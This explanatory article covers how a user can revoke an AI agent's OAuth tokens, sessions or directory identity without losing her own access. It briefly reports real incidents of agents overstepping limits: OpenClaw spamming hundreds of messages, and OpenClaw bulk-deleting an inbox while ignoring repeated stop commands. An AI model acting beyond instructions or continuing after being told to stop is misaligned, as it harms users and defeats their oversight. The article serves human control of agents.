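# Revoking an AI agent's access without locking out its human user

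## What an agent holds when it acts for someone

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions on online services for a person, such as sending mail, booking appointments or filling a shopping basket. It may call a service's programming interface or click through the web pages a person would use. In both cases, the service checks each request for a credential, which can be a password, cookie, token, key or anything else it accepts as proof that the request is allowed. Revoking a credential means making it invalid before it would have expired. When an agent misbehaves, its user will want to revoke the credentials it holds and keep using her own accounts. Whether she can do both depends mostly on whether the agent has its own credentials or uses hers.

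A hypothetical user, Ruth, lets an agent handle her mail, calendar and shopping. For two weeks it answers invitations and reorders coffee. Then it starts sending messages she did not ask for, to colleagues and to people she has not written to in years. A similar case occurred in early 2026, when Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to iMessage. It sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

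### Login, session and cookie

When Ruth opens her mail in a browser, she types her password and perhaps confirms the login on her phone. She does not have to repeat this for every message, because the mail service starts a session that lasts until she logs out or a time limit passes. NIST's *Session Management*, a chapter of the US standards institute's guidelines on digital identity, describes how sessions work. At login, the service generates a random secret of at least 64 bits and shares it with the browser, which needs the secret to continue the session. One time limit applies to the whole session, and another ends it after a period of inactivity.

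The secret is usually stored in a session cookie, a string the website gives the browser after login. *Cookies* (Bingler, 2026), the current draft of the cookie standard, describes the common design, in which the cookie carries only an identifier that the server uses to look up what it has stored about the session. The server therefore treats a request with this string as coming from Ruth. It can do the same when another browser sends a copy, even if the cookie's contents are encrypted.

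An agent can easily act in Ruth's account without a credential of its own if she tells it her password or lets it work where she has already logged in. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* takes the second approach. It is a browser extension through which the Claude model clicks, types and fills in forms on sites where the user is already signed in. With OpenAI's cloud browser for ChatGPT, the user signs in on a remote machine, and MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the browser stores the resulting cookies and not the password. Those cookies belong to a session separate from the ones on her laptop, which matters when she wants to end the agent's session and keep her own.

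### What OAuth was meant to fix

People were handing passwords to software long before there were agents, and security professionals have been warning them against it for as long as there have been passwords, as NIST remarked in a post on agent identity. OAuth is the standard that most large services adopted as the alternative. It lets an application obtain limited access to an account without learning the password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, began with a list of what goes wrong when the account's owner simply shares her password with a third party:

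- The application has to store the password for later use, typically in clear text.
- The service has to keep supporting password login, with all its weaknesses.
- The application gets far more access than it needs, and the owner cannot limit it to some of her data or to a period of time.
- The owner cannot revoke one third party's access without revoking everyone's.
- A break-in at any one application exposes the password and everything behind it.

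The fourth item concerns Ruth. Suppose she has given her mail password to the agent, to a program that files her receipts and to an old calendar app. All three send the mail service the same password. If she changes it to cut off the agent, the receipt program and the calendar app also lose access, and her own phone may too until she enters the new password. The 2012 text describes the owner as "changing the third party's password", evidently a slip. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the October 2026 draft of the successor standard, corrects the wording and retains the objection. It adds that people reuse passwords, so a leak in one place can open accounts elsewhere.

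OAuth gives the application a different credential from the owner's. The standard defines four roles. Ruth is the resource owner, because the mail is hers to share. The agent is the client, and the server that stores her mail is the resource server. The authorization server verifies Ruth's identity, records what she approves and issues tokens. It may be the same machine as the mail server or a separate one, and it can serve several resource servers, such as mail and calendar. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, likewise treats an agent that calls outside services as a client application, however elaborate the model inside it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) maps the four roles onto agents in the same way.

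Connecting the agent to Ruth's mail then goes roughly like this:

1. The agent sends Ruth's browser to the authorization server, with a request that names the permissions it wants.
2. Ruth logs in there. Her password goes to the authorization server and never to the agent.
3. She approves the request. The server sends her browser back to the agent with an authorization code, a temporary credential good only for the next step.
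4. The agent trades the code for an access token and, if the server chooses to issue one, a refresh token.
5. The agent presents the access token to the mail server whenever it wants to read or send something.
6. When the access token expires, the agent presents the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token.

Ruth's recorded approval is the grant, and all the agent's tokens for her mail are issued under it. (The specifications use "authorization grant" more narrowly, for the credential that carries the approval to the client.) The access token is a string that represents certain permissions for a short time. The refresh token lasts longer and is used only to get new access tokens, so the agent sends it only to the authorization server, never to the mail server.

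A token's scope is the set of permissions it carries. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a client that asks for read-only access and receives a token with which it cannot change anything. OAuth leaves each service to define its own scopes, and the resource server has to enforce them. If Ruth had approved only reading, her agent could not have sent any messages with that token. But people tend to approve sending as well, because an assistant that can't reply to mail is less useful. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes a current example. Google's approval screen mentions permission to send email, and Claude by default asks the user before sending each message. That confirmation is a setting in Claude, and the permission Google granted covers sending even if the setting is off.

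Sessions and tokens also end separately. Access and refresh tokens can stay valid long after the person has logged out, so NIST forbids services from treating a token alone as a sign that the person is present. If Ruth logs out of her mail, an agent that holds tokens keeps its access.

### Whom the service sees

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the standard for trading one token for another, distinguishes two ways of acting for someone. In impersonation, the agent has Ruth's rights within some limits, and the service cannot tell it from Ruth. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can see that it is acting for Ruth.

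Sources disagree about how well ordinary OAuth delivers the latter for agents. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that using OAuth 2.0 unmodified for agents forces a choice between replaying the user's token and handing out overly broad fixed keys, because the standard assumes that a person is present to consent and that one client connects directly to one service. South agrees that agents now often act indistinguishably from their users, but he finds that the existing framework works well when the agent stays within one organization's systems and the user is present. Ruth's mail connection is close to that case. Her authorization server records which client it issued the tokens to, and that record may be enough to cut off a single agent, even where the mail server's own logs show only Ruth.

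### Revoking, expiring, stopping, suspending

The messages are still going out, and Ruth wants them to stop. Several different events would do it, and people often run them together.

Expiry happens automatically on a credential's end date, while revocation is a deliberate act that takes effect before then. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) formally defines them as separate conditions. An agent X belonging to user u may do p at time t only if there is a delegation whose dates satisfy t_start ≤ t ≤ t_end *and* which does not count as revoked at t. Waiting for expiry is a poor plan for Ruth. Hardt and colleagues mention servers that extend a refresh token's life as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. Under such a rule, the token of an agent that checks her mail every morning would never expire.

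Stopping the agent's process is different again. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab (Krebs on Security, 2026), asked OpenClaw to suggest what to delete from her inbox and to do nothing until she told it to. The inbox was so large that the software condensed its record of the conversation, lost her instruction, and began deleting mail in bulk. In a screenshot reproduced by Willison (2026), she writes "Do not do that" at 6:01 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03 while the agent keeps issuing commands. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she ran to the computer, and the deletions ended only when she killed every process on it.

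Killing the agent's process stops it, if one can reach the machine, but the mail provider's records don't change and any credential saved on the disk still works. The agent can resume when it restarts, and anyone who has copied the credential file can use it too. Shutting a laptop may not stop the agent either. Notebookcheck points out that ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps working after the user has closed the computer. After revocation, the process may keep running and sending requests, but the service refuses them.

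The mail provider could also suspend Ruth's account. This would stop the messages, but it would lock her out of her own mail, because the provider would refuse her requests as well as the agent's.

A revoked agent may also stay registered with the provider. South distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing its identity, and warns that a compromised agent that keeps its registration and trust relationships is still a dormant threat. For a private user like Ruth, the equivalent of removing the identity is deleting the connection, so that the agent has to ask for her approval again.

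### A test for cutting off the agent alone

Selective revocation means ending all of one agent's access while the person's own access continues. The following test for it does not come from the standards above. Let A be every credential the agent holds or can obtain, and let H be every credential with which the person can log in or stay logged in. The person can cut off the agent alone if the service offers an action, or a series of actions, that invalidates a set of credentials R, where R contains all of A (A ⊆ R) and leaves out at least one usable member of H.

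A includes credentials the agent can obtain as well as those it already holds. An agent with a refresh token can obtain new access tokens, so revoking only the current access token achieves little. An agent that knows a password can open new sessions. An agent that can read Ruth's mail may be able to get into her shop account by requesting a password reset and opening the emailed link. Unless the shop demands further proof, the shop credentials belong in A for as long as the agent has mail access, and Ruth should cut off that access first. Vaults can also shrink A. *AI Identity* describes vaults that keep the real credential and give the agent only a handle to it, so A contains the handle and revoking access means invalidating it.

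If Ruth connected the agent through OAuth, the agent holds a pair of tokens, and she holds her password and cookies. They share no credentials, so she can easily revoke the agent's access without losing her own. If the agent has been working in her browser session, they share a cookie. She can still end that session, because she can log back in with her password. If the agent knows her password, she has to change it, and to do that she must already be logged in somewhere or have another way in, such as a passkey.

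A bare yes or no would treat these cases alike, and they are not alike for Ruth. Hence a scale of what the cut costs her:

| Cost to the person | What Ruth has to do | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; her mail stays open everywhere | The agent had its own tokens, and only those went |
| One new login | Log in again in one browser | The agent worked in her session |
| A password change on every device | Choose a new password and enter it on phone, laptop and tablet | The agent knew her password |
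| Account recovery | Prove to the provider that the account is hers | Nothing in H still works |

The test fails at the bottom of the scale. That could happen if the agent, or someone who had taken it over, changed the user's password and closed her other sessions before she noticed.

The scale measures only the work of getting back in. It doesn't count the messages already sent, or the loss of the receipts program and the old calendar app, which a password change cuts off along with the agent. It also applies to each service separately. NIST notes that sessions at different services begin and end independently, so nothing Ruth does at her mail provider logs the agent out of the shop. After revoking one agent, she may have nothing more to do for her mail and calendar, where the agent had tokens, but have to enter a new shop password on every device, because she had typed her own password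 into the agent's settings.

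## Withdrawing one agent's delegated access

Suppose Ruth keeps her mail and calendar in a Google account and connected the agent through OAuth. The approval screen, as described in Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Client-side Web Applications*, showed her the agent's name, the Google services it would use and a summary of the permissions. She accepted them all, though she could have refused some. Google then issued the agent its tokens. In Google's sample responses, the access token lasts about an hour.

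Two weeks later, she wants to revoke the agent's access. She opens the linked-apps page of her account, selects "Access to your Google Account", finds the agent, opens its details, selects "Remove access" and confirms. Google warns that some of the app's features may stop working.

The authorization server records a user's grant to an agent under the agent's client ID, which identifies a registered application. Removing the agent's access ends that grant and its tokens. The user's password and session cookies don't depend on the grant, so she stays signed in and can keep using her mail in another tab.

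Ruth has to pick the right link, because Google lists several kinds. "Sign in with Google" lets her log in to the agent's own website with her Google account. A "linked account" gives Google access to her account with the app. Only "Access to your Google Account" covers the agent's access to her mail. The same app can have more than one of these links, and Google documents a separate removal procedure for each. If Ruth removed only the sign-in link, she would probably lose her easy way into the agent's settings while the agent kept sending messages.

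### The standard revocation call

OAuth has a standard way to revoke a token, but it was not designed for someone in Ruth's position. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, also known as RFC 7009, defined a request that a client sends when it no longer needs a token. They had in mind a user who logs out, changes identity or uninstalls the app. The exchange goes like this:

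1. The client sends the token to the authorization server's revocation address over an encrypted connection. It can add a hint about whether this is an access token or a refresh token.
2. In the same request, the client identifies itself. A confidential client, which can keep a secret, proves its identity with that secret. A public client, such as an app on a phone, sends only its client ID.
3. The server checks any client credentials and then checks that it issued the token to this client. If either check fails, it refuses the request and returns an error.
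4. The server invalidates the token. Depending on its policy, it may also invalidate related tokens and the grant.
5. The server replies with status 200, the usual web code for success.

The server also replies 200 when the token was already invalid. Lodderstedt and colleagues reasoned that the client could do nothing useful with an error, and that the token is invalid either way. This is sensible for an app cleaning up its own tokens, but it makes a 200 weak evidence that an agent has lost access. If a bug causes the software to send a truncated token, the server still replies 200 and the real token keeps working. A 503 reply (service unavailable) is more informative, because the client must then assume that the token still exists and may try again later.

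Servers must support revoking refresh tokens and should support revoking access tokens, though "should" in internet standards allows exceptions. When a client revokes a refresh token, a server that supports both should also invalidate every access token from the same grant. If the client revokes an access token instead, the server may choose whether to revoke the refresh token too.

An agent that keeps its refresh token can use it to regain access within seconds. Revoking only the refresh token may still leave the agent able to use its last access token until that token expires.

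Resend and Google have each implemented the optional parts in their own way. Resend's *Revoke*, the documentation of an email service for developers, describes a call that ends the whole grant, including every access and refresh token issued under it. Resend rejects any request marked as being for an access token alone. Google accepts either kind of token, and revoking an access token also revokes its corresponding refresh token. With both services, the agent can't use its old refresh token to get a new access token.

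### Who can make the call

The standard revocation call comes from the agent's own software, which holds the token and can identify itself as the right client. Ruth's agent has been ignoring what she wants, so she can hardly rely on the model to make the call. A "disconnect" button in the surrounding software would be more dependable if the developer built it to work without the model. She would still be trusting the developer's code, and Lodderstedt and colleagues did not intend the call as a defense against token theft.

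If the agent runs on her own computer and saves its tokens in a file, she might be able to copy one and send the revocation request herself. Google's documented request contains only the token, while Resend's also needs a client ID. Lodderstedt and colleagues were not very worried that a stranger might revoke a guessed token this way, because the stranger could do far more harm by using it.

Most people, though, need the service to provide a way to revoke access. RFC 7009 allows for this without defining the mechanism. The account's owner may revoke a grant, the server may invalidate tokens to counter a threat, and clients must be ready for either at any time. *Revoking Access*, a guide for developers, describes several situations that call for revocation. A user may find an app listed that she no longer uses. A developer may want to withdraw all the tokens for an application, or may have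 deleted it. The service provider may have found that the application is malicious.

GitHub, the code-hosting service, lets an application's owner revoke the application's access to one user's account at a time. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for OAuth authorizations*, the owner submits one valid access token for the user, and GitHub deletes the user's grant and all the application's tokens for that user.

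An employer may also be able to revoke an agent's access. Google's *Method*, a reference page for administrators, documents a command that takes a user and an application's client ID and deletes all the access tokens that user issued to that application. The administrator can first check the application's name and scopes, which are among the fields listed in Google's *REST Resource*. If Ruth's account belonged to her employer, its IT department could cut off the agent without involving her or logging her out.

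Elastic, a search-software company, lets outside AI applications use its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. According to Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*, users can revoke connections they created, and administrators can revoke connections in the projects they run.

Elastic also warns that removing someone from the company's identity provider, the system that logs staff in, does not automatically revoke her connections, so an administrator has to revoke them by hand. The separation that lets Ruth revoke the agent without losing her login can also leave the agent connected after her employer removes that login.

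### From one token to everything a user has

Revocation controls differ in how much access they end. A broader control is more likely to remove all of the agent's access, but it is also more likely to cut off someone or something else.

| What someone revokes | What ends | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|
| One access token | Use of that token | No one, and the agent may get another |
| One grant | One person's approval of one application, with its tokens | Her other agents or devices, if they share the grant |
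| One task | The permissions for one job | No one, if the service can tell the jobs apart |
| One agent | All its grants, possibly at several services | No one, if the agent has its own registration or identity |
| One registered application | Its connections for all users | Every other user of the application |
| All of a user's tokens | Every connected app, and often her own logins | The person herself, on all her devices |

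Ruth wants to end one grant at each service. In Elastic's product, she does this by revoking a connection. The application stays registered, and she can reconnect it later by repeating the approval steps.

An Elastic administrator can also revoke the whole client, which ends its connections for all users. Elastic shows how many active connections this will affect and requires the administrator to type the client's name to confirm. The affected users cannot reconnect until they have another active client, so the administrator may have to create one and hand out new credentials. Revoking the client protects its other users if an attacker has compromised the application itself, but if the problem is confined to Ruth's copy, her colleagues lose a working tool unnecessarily.

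Descope, which sells login and authorization software, documents an unusually flexible revocation command. It can revoke one user's grant to one agent, a single consent, all of a user's grants on one MCP server, or the grants of all her agents on every MCP server. Descope defines these grants as authorizations that bind a client to a user or other party, so revoking even all of them should leave the user's own login intact. The broadest option would help someone with six agents who can't tell which one is sending the messages. The command also returns the number of records it revoked, and a zero means the filter matched nothing. The standard call returns only a plain 200, which doesn't show whether anything matched.

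*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a much less selective method, in which a security tool or an identity provider sends the authorization server a user's identifier, such as her email address. The server must then revoke all her refresh tokens and make her log in again before it issues new tokens. It should also invalidate her access tokens, although Parecki accepts that some servers can't. The server's reply, status 204, means only that the process has begun. The server may send a separate notice when it finishes, but the draft doesn't require one.

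Parecki expects an order to revoke everything to log the user out of all her devices, because it revokes every token and a person's own apps often use tokens too. His example is a chat app on a phone, which gets tokens from the chat company's server when its user logs in. Ruth would not be locked out, since her password would still work, but she would have to log in again on her phone, tablet and laptop, and reconnect every app she wanted to keep.

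That disruption is reasonable if someone has broken into her account or she has left the company, the situations Parecki describes, but it is a lot for stopping one agent. He also warns that attackers could use the command, since anyone able to send it can log people out, and he recommends giving each caller narrowly limited credentials.

*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that OAuth has no standard command for revoking all of one user's tokens or all the tokens issued to one client. Parecki's proposal, which is still a draft, would add a command for revoking all of a user's tokens. To revoke all of a client's tokens, administrators would still depend on each vendor's own commands.

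### Cancelling one task

Chen and colleagues would also like users to be able to revoke access for a single task rather than a whole grant. In their example, Alice tells her assistant to plan a picnic. The assistant reads her calendar, checks the weather, looks for parks, books a spot and adds the event to the calendar. If Alice says "Cancel the picnic planning", every permission for that task should be revoked at once, and the assistant's other tasks should continue. OAuth has no command for this, so the application would have to record which tokens belong to which task and revoke them one by one.

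On some servers, even that record would not be enough. *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint*, from the authorization server maker Connect2id, describes a server that invalidates all of a client's tokens for a user when any one of them is revoked. If Ruth's agent held one token for answering invitations and another for sorting receipts, revoking the first would also stop it from sorting receipts. Revoking access for a single task therefore requires servers that treat tasks as separate grants, as well as agents that keep track of them.

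Overlapping tasks are another difficulty. The picnic requires reading the calendar, as do most of an assistant's other tasks. After Alice cancels the picnic, an agent with a second token for the calendar can still read it, and the token doesn't stop a confused agent from continuing with the picnic. Cancelling a task would work well for tidying up after an agent that follows instructions. It would do little to stop Ruth's agent, which doesn't follow them, unless the service could check what each request was for.

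Chen and colleagues also call for permissions that expire when the task ends. Their example is a desktop agent that may delete files in one folder until it has finished cleaning up. This would at least leave fewer old permissions that someone has to remember to revoke.

### Two agents under one registration

Suppose Ruth had set up a second copy of the agent to handle bookings for her tennis club. Both copies come from the same developer, use her Google account and present the same client ID. Now the first copy is sending strange messages, but the second is working fine.

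Whether Ruth can keep the second copy depends on how the authorization server records her approvals. Under RFC 7009, a server that keeps a separate grant for each approval can end one grant and leave the other. Resend's call works this way, revoking only the tokens issued under one grant. Connect2id's server would cut off both copies. So would GitHub's deletion command and Google's command for administrators, which identify the target by user and application. Ruth's own page at Google lists apps by the names their developers gave them, so she would probably see one entry for both copies.

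Google lets an application request extra permissions as it needs them and combine them with those the user granted earlier. The combined authorization includes everything the user granted to the developer's project, even when the requests came from different clients, such as desktop and phone versions. Revoking a token for the combined authorization revokes all of those permissions at once.

Sharing a registration can also cut agents off by accident. Google allows 100 refresh tokens per account for each client ID. When an application creates one more, Google invalidates the oldest without warning. Ruth will never reach the limit with two copies, but a company that ran a hundred agents through one account and one registration would disconnect one of them whenever it added another.

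A shared API key is worse. An API key is a fixed string that a service accepts from a program, usually with no approval screen and often with no end date. If five agents use the same key, the service can't tell from the key which one is calling. Revoking it stops all five, along with any script that uses it. Ruth's own login normally still works, but her other four agents lose access until someone creates a new key and installs it in each of them.

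According to figures cited in *AI Identity*, 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. If each agent has its own key or registration, an administrator can revoke one agent's access without cutting off the others, but there are more credentials to manage.

### Clients that register themselves

Some authorization servers let a program register itself and receive a client ID immediately, without a developer filling in a form first. If each copy of the agent registers separately, Ruth's two copies have different client IDs, so the server can revoke one copy's access without affecting the other, even if it records all access by user and client.

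The names are less reliable, though, because a program can register under any name when nobody checks the registration. Ruth may see two entries with the same name on her connected-apps page, or an entry that uses the name of a product she trusts. If the page shows the date she approved each one, that may be her best clue.

Blocking such a client works better for Ruth than for her employer. The program can register again under a new client ID, but the old grant does not carry over, so it needs Ruth's approval again. An administrator who wants to ban the application for all staff may have to keep blocking new client IDs, because each new installation may have a different one. Google's records for administrators include a field that flags applications with an anonymous client ID, which makes unregistered programs easier to find but doesn't identify who made them.

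RFC 7009 allows a client to revoke only tokens issued to that client. If a reinstalled agent registers under a new client ID, it can't use the standard revocation call on the old installation's tokens, even if it finds them on the disk. Those tokens stay valid until they expire, or until Ruth or the service removes the old grant.

### Taking away one permission

Ruth may not want to lose the agent altogether. It sorted her mail well, and she would be happy to let it keep reading messages if it could no longer send them. The standard revocation call can't remove only the permission to send, because it invalidates a token with all its scopes.

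Google lets her choose which permissions to grant when she approves an app, but its instructions for managing the app afterwards describe only removing its access. To narrow the grant, she can remove the app, connect it again and refuse permission to send. Removing it first matters because, if the agent asks for a new approval while the old one is still in force, it can use a setting that adds all her earlier permissions to the new token. A request for read access alone could then produce a token that still allows sending.

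The agent also has to work when the user grants fewer permissions than it requested. Google tells developers to check which scopes the user granted and to turn off the features that need the others. Some company applications, including those marked as trusted, receive either every permission they request or none, so Ruth can't narrow their access on the approval screen.

Scopes may be the wrong tool for her complaint. She wanted the agent to send replies, but objected when it wrote to everyone she knew. Ordinary scopes only let her allow or forbid sending. Chen and colleagues point out that standard scopes can't express a limit such as 100 downloads an hour. A similar cap on messages would have let the agent keep sending replies and limited the damage before she noticed it.

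### Agents in company directories

Companies can also give each agent an entry in the directory that their services check when someone logs in. The Agent ID feature in Microsoft's directory, Entra ID, adds a special kind of entry for agents. As Microsoft describes it, an agent identity has its own identifier and display name, and can have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for it. It has no credentials of its own. A blueprint, the reusable template from which the company created the identity, obtains tokens on its behalf.

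If Ruth's employer had set up her agent this way, she could be its sponsor. She would select the agent in her account portal and choose "Disable agent". According to Microsoft, this keeps people from using the agent and stops Entra from issuing it tokens, just as when an administrator disables it. Her own directory entry does not change, so she can keep working.

Turning the agent back on is harder. EntraDiff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), part of a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records a September clarification that sponsors can't re-enable an agent and need an owner or administrator to do it. This seems good for an emergency, because Ruth can act quickly on a suspicion and someone with technical responsibility can investigate before the agent starts again.

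Microsoft also describes broader controls, such as disabling a blueprint, which blocks all the agents created from it and prevents the creation of new ones. Some blueprints serve several tenants (the separate directories of different organizations), and EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* reports a warning that disabling one globally can break agents in other tenants. Deleting a blueprint removes all the agent identities under it, according to Microsoft.

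An administrator can also block every agent in the company with Conditional Access policies, rules that Entra checks before it issues a token. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* recommends testing these policies in report-only mode first. Existing agents may fail, and helpdesks may have to handle features that silently stop working. Microsoft also warns that teams may respond by running their agents under generic application identities, which are harder to recognize as agents and therefore harder to block later.

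EntraDiff reports that a policy aimed at agent identities does not apply to agents like Ruth's when they act on behalf of a signed-in person, because Entra treats the person as the subject of the token. An administrator could therefore think she had blocked every agent while these kept running. Microsoft offers another policy for these agents, which prevents staff from signing in to them and prevents the agents from acting on behalf of staff. It covers only agent resources, so it does not lock staff out of their own mail.

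The shared blueprint is a possible weakness. Since the agents have no credentials of their own, someone who stole the blueprint's credential could presumably still get tokens for its other agents after an administrator disabled one. Microsoft advises rotating (replacing) credentials before re-enabling a compromised agent. If the stolen credential belongs to the blueprint, rotating it affects every agent that relies on it.

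Not every agent has one of these identities yet. Earlier versions of Microsoft's tools registered agents as ordinary applications, and Microsoft only began automatically migrating those built in its Copilot Studio in September 2026, according to EntraDiff. Microsoft also has a policy in preview for forgotten agents, which an administrator has to turn on. It notifies the owner after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455.

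Okta, a rival identity company, sells a similar product with what it calls a kill switch, which its support article describes as a manual procedure. The administrator disables the agent's record, then the linked application, then the associated authorization server. The agent can then get no new tokens, but those it already has remain valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. If other applications get their tokens from the same authorization server, disabling it will stop them from getting new ones too.

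Okta's support article explains that an agent's misbehavior does not trigger the kill switch, and that automatic triggers are planned but not yet available. It tells administrators who need a fast response to set up alerts and keep written instructions for cutting off an agent by hand. Techzine's launch coverage had reported that Okta could revoke access immediately if an agent strayed from its task, by using its Universal Logout feature to deactivate all of the agent's tokens. An administrator may still be able to cut off an agent quickly, but only after noticing that something is wrong.

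Okta has a stronger option for companies that route an agent's requests through Okta's Agent Gateway, which sits between agents and the services they use. According to Okta's documentation of status types, deactivating such an agent also blocks requests made with unexpired tokens. The agent's ownership, credentials and sign-on settings stay in place, so an administrator can reactivate it later, but it must then authenticate again to get a new token.

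A directory can withhold only the tokens it issues, and a gateway can block only the requests that pass through it. An agent that had Ruth's shop password could therefore still log in to the shop directly, without going through either one.

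## Cutting off an agent that shares its user's session or password

Suppose instead that Ruth installed the agent as an extension in the browser she uses for everything, and it sent the strange messages from her open mail tab. Her connected-apps page doesn't list it because she never approved an OAuth grant. To cut it off, she has to revoke or change credentials she uses herself, and the disruption depends on which ones the agent has used.

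### The agent in her own browser

The agent's requests reach the mail service from Ruth's computer, with Ruth's cookie, so they look like Ruth's own. Amazon raised this problem in a lawsuit over Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant from the AI company Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon alleged that it could not distinguish the assistant's activity in a logged-in account from a human customer's.

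Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for example in the user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify its software. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant. A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but an appeals court vacated it in August. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026) explains that the appeals court, ruling on anti-hacking law, reasoned that the user's browser accesses Amazon and the assistant functions as a tool. Because such an agent works through the customer's browser, a shop that can't recognize an unlabelled agent by its behavior can stop it only by ending the customer's session or blocking her account.

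Ruth should therefore remove the extension first, then sign out of her mail and log back in. If she signs out while the extension is still running, the agent loses access only until she logs back in. The mail service then puts a new session cookie in the same browser, and the agent can continue.

If the extension only clicked and typed in Ruth's tabs, she can remove it and stay signed in. But some extensions can read cookies, and she can't easily tell whether this one sent copies elsewhere. Signing out guards against that, and she only has to log in again. With a browser that has a built-in assistant, like Comet, she can sign out of every site and switch to another browser. Uninstalling the browser without signing out leaves her sessions open on the sites' servers.

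A browser profile stores the cookies that keep Ruth signed in, so an agent working in her profile could have used any site where she was signed in, including her shop and her bank as well as her mail. She has to end each of those sessions separately.

Single sign-on adds a second session to end. If Ruth logs in to the shop with her Google account, Google confirms her identity and the shop starts its own session. NIST points out that when a site's session expires, the session at the identity provider may still be open and can produce a new login without the password. An agent that still has her Google session could therefore get back into the shop, so she should end that session first. She must then end the shop's session too. Microsoft describes the same arrangement for company applications, where the user gets one session cookie from Entra and another from the application, and Entra can't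 directly revoke the application's cookie.

Ruth would have had less to do if she had given the agent its own browser profile and logged in to her account there. Google's *See devices with account access* explains that signing in on a new browser or in a private window can create a separate session, and a separate profile should have the same effect. She could then have ended the agent's session from her account page and stayed signed in everywhere else. A user can end the session of an agent in a cloud browser the same way.

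Her main difficulty would be finding the right entry. Google may list several sessions under one device name, and it advises users who are unsure to sign out of all of them. The times shown don't help much, because they include automatic background syncing.

### Deleting a cookie and ending a session

If Ruth clears her cookies instead of signing out, she deletes her browser's copy of the session cookie, but the session stays open on the server and any other copy still works. Closing the browser doesn't end the session on the server either. Mozilla's *Session management*, a guide for web developers, explains that a browser deletes some cookies when it closes, but many sites set an expiry date so that their cookies survive a restart.

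A server ends an ordinary session by deleting the session's record. Some sites keep no such record and instead give the browser a signed token that contains the session details. Any of the site's servers will accept the token if its signature is valid. Mozilla notes that this makes a token difficult to revoke once issued.

OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for web developers. *V7*, the chapter on sessions in its security standard, requires an application to refuse any further use of a session after logout. With an ordinary session, the application has to invalidate the session data on its own servers. With signed tokens, it can keep a list of the tokens that users have ended, reject all of a user's tokens issued before a certain time, or change that user's signing key.

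NIST's rule is weaker on this point. It requires the "session subject", meaning the user's software, to erase or invalidate the secret at logout. Under a literal reading, a browser would comply by deleting its own cookie, even if a copy of that cookie still worked.

OWASP's *Testing for logout functionality* describes how to check whether logging out of a site ends the session. The tester saves the session cookie, logs out, puts the old cookie back and reloads a page that requires a login. If the page opens, logging out only removed the cookie from the browser, and the session still works.

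A session that nobody revokes eventually times out, but an agent can delay that. Under NIST's rules, any activity resets the inactivity timer, so an agent that checks Ruth's mail every few minutes can keep the session open until it reaches its overall time limit.

### Cookies on another machine

An agent may also work from a copy of Ruth's cookies. The extension could have sent them to its developer's server, or she could have copied her browser profile to a rented machine so that the agent could work overnight. The mail service then receives requests from two places in what looks like one session. Mozilla suggests that sites treat a new IP address or device as a possible sign of theft and ask for a new login. If the mail service doesn't do this, an unfamiliar location may be the only sign Ruth sees, because copying a cookie doesn't add a session to the list on her account page.

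The user first has to remove the extension from her laptop, or it may send out her next session cookie as well. Removing it won't stop an agent that runs elsewhere, so she then has to end the session on the server. The sign-out button does this on any site that follows OWASP's rule.

If Ruth cleared her cookies, she would lose the session while the agent's copy kept working, and she could no longer use the sign-out button to end it. She would have to log in again, find the old session in her account's list and end it there. OWASP requires sites to let users view their sessions and end any or all of them, after confirming their identity with at least one factor, such as a password. If Ruth can't tell which session the agent copied, she can end them all and log in again on each device. She doesn't need to change her password, because the agent never had it.

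### Sessions tied to one device

Google has added a defense against copied cookies to its Chrome browser. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, describe how it works:

1. When the session starts, Chrome creates a pair of cryptographic keys in the computer's security hardware. The private key can't leave the machine.
2. The site stores the public key and gives Chrome a session cookie that lasts only a short time.
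3. When Chrome needs a new cookie, it proves to the site that it has the private key.
4. The site checks the proof and issues another short-lived cookie.

A copied cookie works on another machine until it expires, but that machine can't renew it. The agent on Ruth's rented server would therefore soon lose access, even if she had forgotten about it. Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in session theft from accounts with this protection, but they give no figure.

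Device-bound sessions would not stop the extension in Ruth's own browser. Chrome renews the cookie in the background, so an agent that clicks and types in her tabs stays signed in along with her, without needing access to the private key. These sessions might help the agent stay longer, because NIST lets sites extend their session time limits when they use this kind of protection.

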